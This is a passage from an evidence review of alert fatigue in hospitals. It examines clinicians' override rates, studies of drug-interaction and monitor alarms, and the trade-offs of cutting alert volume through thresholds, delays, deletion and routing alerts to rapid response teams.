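This is fairly good evidence that the reviewers were identifying real danger, but it probably overstates how much harm the overrides caused. The sickest patients take the most drugs, stay the longest and have the most adverse events whatever their doctors do with alerts. The count also includes potential events, not just definite ones. The link between inappropriate overrides and adverse events may also be partly circular. In Rehr's study, which Wong co-authored, reviewers judged an override for a drug continued from home inappropriate if the record showed a possible adverse reaction to it during the stay. If reviewers in the harm study followed a similar rule, part of the link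 was true by definition.

### An appropriate override may still be a careless one

If only one alert in 100 is warranted and a doctor dismisses all of them unread, reviewers who sample the overrides will find about 99% appropriate, even though the doctor missed every warranted alert. The 92% for outpatient allergy alerts could therefore reflect careful reading or a habit of dismissing alerts that are mostly unwarranted. To tell which, reviewers need to know what share of warranted alerts clinicians followed, which they can calculate only if they examine accepted alerts as well as overrides.

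For the same reason, a high override rate doesn't measure alert fatigue, though many researchers use it that way. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one gave a working definition of fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

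Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If tired clinicians are dismissing everything, the rates should be similar for all types. In Nanji's outpatient data the rates differed, and overrides of interaction alerts were the least often appropriate, even though these alerts were not the most often overridden. Clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have explained them badly. The remedy would then be a clearer warning, and making the rule more selective could make the software miss dangerous combinations.

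This reasoning is useful but not conclusive. Newton and colleagues interviewed junior doctors, some of whom recognised alerts by title or colour and cancelled them on sight. A doctor who has learned to ignore one kind of alert but still reads another would have uneven override rates despite being fatigued. Ray's team proposes a better measure, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated it, and a hospital would need to have assessed whether its clinicians' responses were appropriate before the fall began.

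### What the recorded reasons reveal

Many systems ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. These reasons are often uninformative, so reviewing them may not replace the slower work of reading records.

In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected the override reasons available at 10 US sites and found 177 different ones. One site offered three choices and another offered 100. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

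At the hospital in Medina, the most common reason for overriding an alert was "will monitor", at 33%, followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27.1%. So about 60% of the recorded reasons described something the clinician intended to do. The share was higher in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

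Some of these clinicians surely did what they said. "Will monitor" can be the right response to an interaction that is safe with regular blood tests. But the software usually doesn't arrange the monitoring. Wright and colleagues point out that the clinician must take a further step after dismissing the alert, unless the alert offers a way to order the test. They also found that some clinicians entered reasons that left the matter to other staff, who often cannot see those reasons.

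An auditor can check some override reasons against the patient's record. If a doctor wrote "will monitor" when overriding an alert about a drug that affects potassium, there should be a potassium test in the following days. If there isn't one, the override needs a closer look. The auditor can't check "benefit outweighs risk" this way and has to reconstruct the decision from the patient's notes.

Override reasons based on a patient's history are easier to verify but can also be wrong. Poly and colleagues mention a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The prescriber overrode the alert, saying the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and the patient developed a rash.

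Even the reason "Inaccurate warning", which should help auditors find faulty rules, was useful for only some alerts. Rehr and colleagues examined 93 high-priority overrides with this reason and found that the doctor was right in 61, including the saline and seafood cases, which a hospital could fix. For drug interactions the reason was misleading, since all 15 warnings were accurate by the reviewers' criteria. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts in those units ever chose it, so an auditor relying on it would have missed nearly all of the unhelpful alerts. Zhao, Schneider and Decker, in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, want pharmacy systems to offer more specific reasons. That might help, although a busy clinician given 100 reasons may just pick the first.

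### Do interaction alerts help patients?

So far the reviewers have assumed that following a warranted alert is good for the patient. Few researchers have tested this. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, that compared care with interaction alerts to similar care without them. The studies included 43,413 patients in all. With alerts, the odds that clinicians would prescribe as intended roughly doubled, though the estimate was imprecise. The alerts did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so after three decades of research the true effect could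 still be a substantial reduction or a moderate increase. Deaths were rare and did not differ significantly.

In the largest hospital study to look at harm directly, *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues followed five Australian hospitals as they moved to electronic records. Two switched interaction alerts on and three left them off. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from six months before and six months after the change, looking for interactions whether or not an alert had fired. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5%, harmed a patient. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the number of clinically relevant interactions.

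The 0.5% helps to explain why doctors override so much. A doctor who ignores a warning about a possible interaction will almost always see nothing bad happen, and will learn to ignore such warnings. The low rate doesn't mean that interactions are harmless, because one patient can have dozens of them. In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) looked at the 1,144 patients in the same five hospitals who were taking opioids, and found that 11 of them, about 1%, were harmed by an interaction.

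The opioid analysis also shows why a low override rate could be misleading. After the alerts arrived, the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction fell by 45%, but the odds of a clinically relevant one did not change. Doctors seem to have responded by avoiding combinations that mattered little. A hospital that looked only at how often doctors accepted alerts would have counted those changes as a success.

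The Australian study did not assign hospitals to alerts at random, included only five hospitals, and had so few harmed patients that it could have missed a real reduction in harm. It also tested broad sets of interaction alerts, and a narrower set may do better. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that in a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, showing alerts only for high-risk interactions reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received by 12%. This figure does not show whether fewer patients were harmed.

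In *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* (Australian Pharmacist), Melissa Baysari, who led the five-hospital study, said she would not recommend turning on interaction alerts without smarter technology to select them. Her team had struggled to find hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they were a safety net. She thinks this assumption is unfair to clinicians, who have to work out which alerts are relevant as their organisation adds more, and who get the blame when they click past a warning and something goes wrong.

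## Is there a volume at which clinicians stop checking alerts properly?

In criticising organisations for adding alerts, Baysari assumes that each new alert makes the others harder to check. If that is true, there may be a volume at which clinicians stop checking alerts properly, and a hospital could try to stay below it. Whether such a limit exists depends partly on why clinicians stop responding, for which researchers have proposed three mechanisms.

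Cognitive overload means having too much information and too little time to pick out the relevant alerts. If it explains poor responses, clinicians should respond worse when several alerts arrive together or the patient is complicated, and better when the load drops. Desensitisation means that clinicians respond less to an alert after repeated exposure to it. If this is the explanation, responses to a new alert should be good at first and then steadily worsen, even if clinicians receive no more alerts in total than before.

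Ray and colleagues also list distrust, in which clinicians learn from false alarms that a warning is unreliable. Psychologists have found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, a pattern called probability matching. If distrust is the main cause, the share of false alerts matters more than the number of alerts, and 40 accurate alerts a shift could get a better response than ten inaccurate ones.

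Overload and distrust can occur together, but they need different remedies. A cap on alert volume would relieve overload but do little to reduce distrust if most of the remaining alerts were still wrong.

### Reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using three and a half years of records from a network of clinics in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians, mostly family doctors, received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician saw 3.2 reminders per patient visit and accepted about a fifth of them.

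Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. This is a ratio of rates, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. It is easy to misread as a ratio of odds, which would understate the fall, especially when acceptance is high. If acceptance starts at 50%, a 30% fall in the rate brings it to 35%, but a 30% fall in the odds would bring it only to 41%.

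About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Clinicians with a higher share of these repeats accepted fewer reminders, with acceptance 10% lower for each additional five percentage points. Ancker and colleagues could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. They read the result as support for overload, but it fits distrust about as well, since a doctor who sees the same reminder for the same patient a third time has good reason to think it adds nothing.

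Other results fit overload less well. Clinicians with more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders, although an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular afternoon was. More surprisingly, each additional drug alert per visit was associated with nearly twice the acceptance of reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients. That is plausible, but such a difference could also explain some of the 30% drop.

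The larger problem is that the 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, not from an experiment that gave doctors one more reminder per visit and measured the effect. Ignoring reminders could also be the cause of receiving more of them, because if a reminder keeps appearing until somebody acts on it, a doctor who ignores reminders will receive more reminders and more repeats. The drug alerts can't settle the question because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall.

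Ancker's team tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and that drop probably reflects patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The team concluded that the data did not support desensitisation. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands a year may have stopped noticing the format long before. The team also cites an earlier study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation therefore seems to affect some alerts, though perhaps not all.

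### What happens to one alert as others multiply

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed a single passive alert at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. It appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Doctors could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening a link to guidance or recording what was being done. The data cover 55,649 visits to 418 doctors over 41 months.

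The researchers counted the other alerts in the same visit and, separately, all the alerts the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. Neither count included medication alerts. The table gives response rates adjusted for differences among doctors and among patients. The daily figures assume a five-day week.

| Alerts seen in previous 90 days | Approximate alerts per working day | Depression alerts with a response |
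|---|---|---|
| Under 125 | Under 2 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 2 to 5 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 5 to 11 | 32% |
| Over 720 | Over 11 | 20% |

Doctors in the most exposed group were half as likely to respond to an alert as those in the least exposed group. The published odds ratio of 0.38 looks like a larger drop because it compares odds, not probabilities. The response rate rose slightly before it fell, so a straight line would fit these doctors' responses poorly. The median in this sample was 333 alerts, but the decline could have begun anywhere around that number, so it shouldn't be treated as the point at which responses start to fall.

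Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate to the depression alert was 35% when it appeared alone and 30% when it appeared with three or more others. This effect was clear only among doctors in the middle two groups of the table. Murad and colleagues suggest that doctors with few recent alerts can cope with several at once, while those with the most already respond so rarely that a few more make no difference. If so, a hospital could test a new alert in a clinic with few alerts, find no harm to the existing ones, and get a different result in a clinic with more.

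This is better evidence than the New York comparison because the findings held in a model that removes fixed differences between doctors. Careless doctors who happen to receive many alerts therefore can't explain the result. The response rate stayed between 50% and 60% until June 2019, when the average number of competing alerts doubled, and then fell gradually over many months. Time might explain part of the result, because the depression alert was also getting older and the reported model did not adjust for the date.

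A doctor who didn't click on an alert may still have addressed the patient's depression. Psychiatrists responded to only 8% of these alerts, compared with 35% for internists, presumably because they were already treating the depression and didn't need the alert.

### Nurses' responses to monitor alarms

Bedside monitors allow a more direct measurement, because a camera can record how long a nurse takes to reach the patient. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about vital signs and heart rhythms, 99% on the general ward and 87% in intensive care were not actionable.

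The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and to three-quarters of the alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three-quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three-quarters |
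|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In a statistical model fitted to these data, average response times rise from 2.8 to 5.3 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The raw ward figures are less tidy. After 80 or more useless alarms, the median response time was slightly shorter than usual, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. A hospital that monitored only the median would have missed these delays. This group contains only 58 alarms, so its exact figures could easily be off.

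The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient's monitor has sounded 80 times may also be busier than usual, or may have just checked the child and know that the alarm is false. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in a general children's unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they judged that the patient needed nothing further. Some of these judgements are the kind of checking that a hospital wants.

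Bonafide's team later filmed another 38 nurses. Their response times lengthened by 15% with every hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, response times would double in five hours, though the cause could be either the alarms or tiredness. Bonafide suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms might matter more than recent exposure, which fits the UCLA finding that the previous 90 days mattered more than the current visit.

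Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses also came faster when an earlier alarm had needed intervention. This would be expected if distrust of alarms slows nurses down, since one true alarm makes the next more believable. But a nurse who has just had to treat a child has other reasons to hurry.

Higher alarm volume also slows responses to less severe alarms more than to severe ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff acknowledged the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. Based on their results, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider urgent and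 let the others wait. However, acknowledging an alarm doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

### High override rates without high volume

Clinicians can override most alerts even when they receive few, which suggests that volume is not the main reason for overrides. In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) found that 461 doctors in a large teaching hospital system received 2,455 drug interaction and allergy alerts over four days, an average of 1.3 each per day, and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a doctor received explained about 3% of the variation in override rates, and even that could have been due to chance. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

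The result is good evidence that fatigue doesn't explain every high override rate. Hardly anyone is worn out by one or two drug alerts a day, and the doctors more likely found these alerts unhelpful. But the study can't rule out an effect of volume, because with so few alerts per doctor it had little chance of detecting what happens at 20 or 50 a day. It also counted only two types of drug alert, so the doctors may have been tired of others.

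Few researchers have examined whether higher alert volume makes inappropriate overrides more common. Ancker and colleagues cite one small chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts judged whether each override was appropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more direct evidence of overload than a fall in alert acceptance.

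Clinicians' accounts also suggest that volume is only part of the problem. The junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed complained about the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or bunched together. One described constant repetition as "boy who cried wolf", and some had come to mistrust the whole system. Others were dealing with pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages at the same time, which a count of the hospital's alerts would not include.

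All 20 doctors were affected by alert fatigue to some degree, but none described being fatigued by every alert. Newton and colleagues therefore describe fatigue as a continuum, where a doctor's position depends on the type of alert, the time of day and the pressure of work. Doctors could also move in both directions along it. Some started reading alerts again after making a mistake, then went back to clicking through them when nothing else went wrong.

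The lack of an agreed measure makes these findings harder to combine. Ray and colleagues found only one working definition of alert fatigue, and it can't be used to ask how many alerts cause fatigue because it defines fatigue as a large number of alerts. They propose defining it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which at least separates fatigue from its cause. The fall must be sustained because a bad month in flu season could otherwise be mistaken for fatigue. None of the studies above would meet this definition, since they mostly measured clicks or speed.

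### When a looser threshold helps fewer patients

Even without an agreed definition, a hospital can ask at what volume extra alerts stop helping more patients. The number of true alerts that staff act on is the total number of alerts, times the share that are true, times the share of true alerts that staff act on. Lowering the alert threshold usually produces more true alerts, but if it also makes staff less responsive, the number they act on can fall.

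The figures in this table are invented. They assume that staff answer true and false alerts equally often.

| Per shift | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10 | 40 |
| Share that are true | 40% | 15% |
| True alerts | 4 | 6 |
| Share answered | 90% | 50% |
| True cases acted on | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| False alerts answered | 5.4 | 17 |

In a silent test, where nobody responds to alerts, the loose threshold would look better because it finds six cases instead of four. In use, it leads staff to act on fewer cases and spend three times as much effort on false alerts. Staff would act on more cases with the loose threshold only if they responded to more than 60% of its alerts.

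The same calculation can be done with sepsis data from Mass General Brigham, where a threshold of 9 caught 24 cases per 1,000 encounters and a higher threshold caught about 18, with less than half as many flags. The lower threshold therefore helps more patients only if staff respond to its alerts more than three-quarters as often as they would at the higher one. If they responded half as often, which was the difference between the least and most exposed doctors at UCLA, they would act on a third fewer cases than with the higher threshold. Nobody has measured how far responses would fall, and a silent evaluation can't measure this because staff don't see the alerts.

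The assumption that staff answer true and false alerts equally often is probably too pessimistic. UCLA doctors responded more often when the depression score was higher, and the Philadelphia nurses reached patients with lethal heart rhythm alarms in about a minute, versus ten minutes for other alarms. If staff at the loose threshold answer half of all alerts, including 80% of the true ones, they act on 4.8 cases, and the loose threshold is better. Two hospitals with the same alert volume and overall response rate could therefore need different thresholds.

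A breaking point in this sense can occur without a sudden drop in acceptance. If the New York estimate is right and doctors accept 40% of reminders when there is one per visit, then over 100 visits they would accept 40 reminders at one per visit, 56 at two, 59 at three and 55 at four. The acceptance rate falls by the same proportion with each added reminder, but beyond three per visit doctors accept fewer in total. This calculation treats a difference between clinicians as the effect of adding a reminder, so three is an illustration and no hospital should adopt it as a limit.

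### Why no single number will do

The studies suggest very different limits. Doctors in Bryant's hospitals received 1.3 drug alerts a day and overrode nearly all of them. UCLA doctors responded best to the depression alert when they had been seeing two to five alerts per working day. The typical clinician in Ancker's study received about 4,200 reminders a year, enough to fall in UCLA's highest-exposure group, and still accepted about a fifth. In Sweden, staff dealing with one alarm every 30 seconds usually acknowledged the severe ones within seconds. Some of this variation arises because the studies counted different things, but much of it probably reflects differences in how useful and urgent the alerts were.

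Clinicians also accept more false alerts when the stakes are higher. One clinician Khan and Schnipper interviewed said that false positives were tolerable for more serious conditions. Another often disagreed with the sepsis flag and did not think it had ever led them to a new case. A national limit of, say, ten alerts per shift would count a cardiac arrest warning and a flu vaccine reminder as equal burdens.

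*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wireless monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that looked at alerting. In a few cases, teams deliberately switched the alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience had worn out the nursing staff. A breaking point like this is obvious without statistics, but by then the hospital has lost the useful alarms too.

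To find the decline earlier, a hospital can use its own data to check whether the same clinicians still respond to the alerts that matter as their alert volume changes. Comparing a busy ward with a quiet one would mix up the effect of volume with differences in patients and staff. The hospital would also need to keep measuring for months. At UCLA, responses to the depression alert declined gradually over many months after the number of competing alerts doubled, so a check in the first few weeks could easily have missed the decline.

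## Can alert volume be cut without missing patients?

A hospital whose clinicians have begun to ignore alerts can change thresholds, delay alarms by a few seconds, delete alerts, display them less intrusively or send them to a different team. Some hospitals have cut their alarms by more than half this way. Showing that the cuts harmed no patients is harder. If a patient gets worse and no alert fires, the alert log doesn't record it, so a hospital that counts only its alerts will treat every reduction as a success.

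### Changing the threshold

A team of nurses, lung specialists and quality staff at UCSF asked whether the low-oxygen alarm could sound at 88% instead of 92%. They found that in 70% of alarms the patient's saturation never fell below 88%, and that half of all alarms ended within 30 seconds. Horton writes in Becker's Hospital Review that waiting for 88% delayed detection by 11 seconds. At 58 alarms per patient per day, a 70% cut would leave about 17.

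The change needed no new equipment. UCSF piloted it in two units, where staff audited charts to check that orders specified the new limit and paged doctors to correct those that didn't. The team also tracked harm and calls for urgent help. Horton reports the fall in alarms but no results on harm, and says the team is still monitoring patient outcomes.

The 11 seconds is reassuring for a patient whose oxygen is dropping fast, but not for one who stays at 89% for an hour. That patient used to set off an alarm and no longer does. An oxygen level of 89% may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease, but after surgery it could be an early sign of trouble.

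Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023) reports that Children's Mercy Kansas City made a similar change, from 90% to 88%. The hospital also reduced the number of patients on continuous monitors by making occasional checks the default and requiring a reason for continuous monitoring. The team argued that excess alarms can harm children by leading to overdiagnosis and longer stays. That may be right, but a child without a continuous monitor sets off no alarm between checks, however low their oxygen falls. The hospital therefore needs to know whether staff now discover some children's deterioration later.

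### Making the alarm wait

Many alarms stop before anyone can reach the bed. With a delay, the monitor sounds only if the reading stays beyond the limit for a set time. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to estimate how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would set off per day under different settings.

| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit of 85% | Limit of 87% | Limit of 89% |
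|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

With an oxygen alarm limit of 89% and a delay of 20 seconds, doubling the delay removes 39% of alarms, lowering the limit to 87% removes 57%, and doing both removes 75%. The risk to patients is easier to predict with the longer delay. A patient who stays at 88% for an hour still sets off an alarm, 20 seconds later, but never sets one off under the lower limit. A delay can still prevent alarms for a patient whose oxygen repeatedly dips for short periods.

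Estimates like these can be too optimistic. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and adding a ten-second delay might together remove 55% of oxygen alarms. The paper calls this a hypothetical maximum, because the data didn't show which readings would have kept falling, and it describes the safety of the new limits as debatable.

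Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, tested alarm delays on real patients at Stanford's children's hospital. They reprogrammed the monitors in a heart unit and an intensive care unit to sound an alarm only after a set time or when certain conditions held. They counted alarms for four weeks at a time, before the change, after it and two years later. The median number of alarms per patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit, and the reduction lasted. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, though families did not report better sleep. The team's earlier poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (2022), covers only alarms for extra heartbeats, low oxygen and breathing rate, for which the median fell from five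 or six per patient-day to none.

Unlike UCSF, Yang's team has published safety results. Neither unit had an increase in rapid response calls (in which staff summon a specialist team to the bedside), emergency transfers or resuscitations. But each four-week period covered only about 2,000 patient-days, and resuscitations are rare. Even if staff had resuscitated nobody in the weeks after the change, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5 per 1,000 patient-days. The rapid response figure is also ambiguous, because staff call the team when they notice a child getting worse. If quieter monitors made them notice less, calls might fall.

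*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes how a Mayo Clinic team changed alarm limits and delays in steps in its newborn intensive care unit. At each step, the team recorded how much of the time the babies' oxygen stayed within the target range of 90% to 95%. If a new setting left babies with too little oxygen for longer, this more sensitive measure could show it within a few weeks, well before there were enough deaths or resuscitations to count.

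Changing the settings does not always reduce fatigue, either. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit* reports on a pilot in a transplant and heart intensive care unit. The pilot changed limits, lengthened delays, retrained the nurses and switched off the atrial fibrillation alarm, because the alarm for an irregular heart rate covered the same problem.

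### Deleting alerts

Alerts in the health record need a different approach, since most come from rules that somebody at the hospital once asked for. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which staff took each alert through ten steps. According to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, they reviewed the alert's data and supporting clinical evidence, discussed improvements with the people affected, made the changes in a test version of the record, and evaluated the result. One alert they reviewed warns doctors not to order live vaccines for patients with weakened immune systems. Few hospitals would want to delete it, but they might well find that it fires for the wrong patients. This kind of repair is slow, and Vanderbilt has more than 80 doctors trained to build alerts.

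Parkview Health in Indiana is more willing to delete alerts. Its associate chief medical information officer, Hasan Ahmad, described the process in a SeamlessMD podcast, *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*. Whoever proposes an alert must define success and failure in advance. Staff check the alert after 30 and 60 days, and remove it if it still isn't working at 90. A single committee, which includes clinicians, can retire alerts. Parkview has cut its interruptive alerts by about 25%, or more than 100,000 a month.

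Ahmad says Parkview monitored safety throughout and that "nothing bad happened", which he takes as a sign that the deleted alerts weren't doing anything. This is weak evidence, because people may never connect a doctor's error to the deleted alert that would have caught it. Ahmad also argues that alerts overridden 95% of the time protect no one, but the other 5% may include every patient who needed the warning.

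He argues for removing an alert that fired 94,000 times in six months because it led to action only 1% of the time. But 1% is still about 940 actions. If most of those were clicks to dismiss the alert, the hospital would lose little by deleting it. If 20 of them prevented a serious error, it would do better to narrow the rule so that it fires for patients like those 20. Someone would have to read a sample of the records to find out, which is a small job compared with handling 94,000 interruptions.

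### Colours instead of pop-ups

A hospital can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted interruptions to be proportionate to the danger. One was happy for an alert about a serious safety risk to be very prominent and require a response.

A teaching hospital in Seoul shows medication alerts under the prescription as the doctor types, instead of in pop-ups. Each alert is red, orange or blue according to its seriousness, and disappears if the doctor changes the order as advised. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million of these alerts over 18 months in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, well below the average of about 80% for drug-interaction alerts. But more than half of the hospital's alerts were about doses and under 3% were about interactions, so the lower rate may not be due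 to the design.

The override rate also began to climb after about a year, though the hospital made no significant change to the software. The rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. As with UCLA's depression alert, doctors may tire even of alerts that never interrupt them. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so it is unclear whether doctors were missing more of the important warnings.

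The best evidence for a passive display comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN, a colour-coded risk score in the health record. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* explains that the software looks for patterns in nurses' documentation that suggest they are watching a patient more closely. A doctor who sees the score learns that the nurses may be worried. The trial assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or continue as usual. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

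The trial assigned units at random, so its evidence is much stronger than that from the monitor studies. It shows that a tool can save lives without interrupting anyone. But it compared CONCERN with no score, not with the same score shown as a pop-up, so it doesn't establish that a hospital could safely turn its existing pop-ups into coloured icons.

### Sending alerts to a dedicated team

In 2023, RWJBarnabas Health set up a committee to test the Deterioration Index at its main hospital. The committee looked at how often alerts fired and for whom. It adjusted the tool, which was too sensitive, and then divided scores into green, yellow and red, with red starting at 60. It also decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

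The software also suppresses alerts that would add little. The team gets no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The six-hour limit partly solves the problem of duplicate alerts when two scores flag the same patient. Duke's hospitals pause their deterioration pages for six hours after each one, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. Such pauses also need testing, because a simulated eight-hour pause made the Epic sepsis model worse at identifying patients who were about to develop sepsis.

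In a *NEJM AI* study of 23,132 patients at the 11 hospitals, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) attributes the improvement to staff education, greater awareness and alerts that reached the right team.

This was a before-and-after study, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed. For example, the hospitals were finishing a move to Epic's record system, and death rates may already have been falling. The raw figures imply that the odds of death fell by 24%, but the fall was 18% after adjustment for differences in risk, which suggests that the later patients were also somewhat less likely to die to begin with.

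A subtler problem is that the score determines who counts as high-risk. After training, staff may record vital signs and nursing assessments more often. More patients with a brief abnormal reading would then reach a score of 60, and the death rate among "high-risk" patients would fall even if no lives had been saved. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. If another 330 patients reach the threshold, and 5% of them die, the death rate drops to 18.6%. There is no sign that this happened at RWJBarnabas, and risk adjustment should correct for some of it. Counting deaths among all patients would avoid the problem.

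Kaiser Permanente tested a similar programme with a stronger study design. Remote nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients and passed their findings to rapid response teams. Nineteen hospitals adopted it at different times between 2016 and 2019, so *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) could compare patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have the programme yet. Mortality within 30 days was lower at hospitals with the programme. Someone still had to deal with the false alerts, but this fell to the remote nurses instead of ward staff.

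### Patients just below the threshold

Stanford researchers found another way to separate the effect of the Deterioration Index from other influences. On four of the hospital's general medicine units, a score of 65 or more triggered an alert, according to The Hospitalist. A patient who scores 66 is barely sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first gets an alert. Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold is therefore a little like an experiment. Both groups are in hospital over the same period, so general improvements in care can't explain a difference between them.

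*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared outcomes with and without an alert in 963 patients. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with an alert, but the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1, so the benefit could be large or very small. The alert also came with a new routine in which nurses and doctors discussed the patient, so the alert alone might have achieved less.

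Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while the system at RWJBarnabas was meant to increase these calls. A hospital that judges its alerts by the number of calls has to decide beforehand whether it wants more or fewer.

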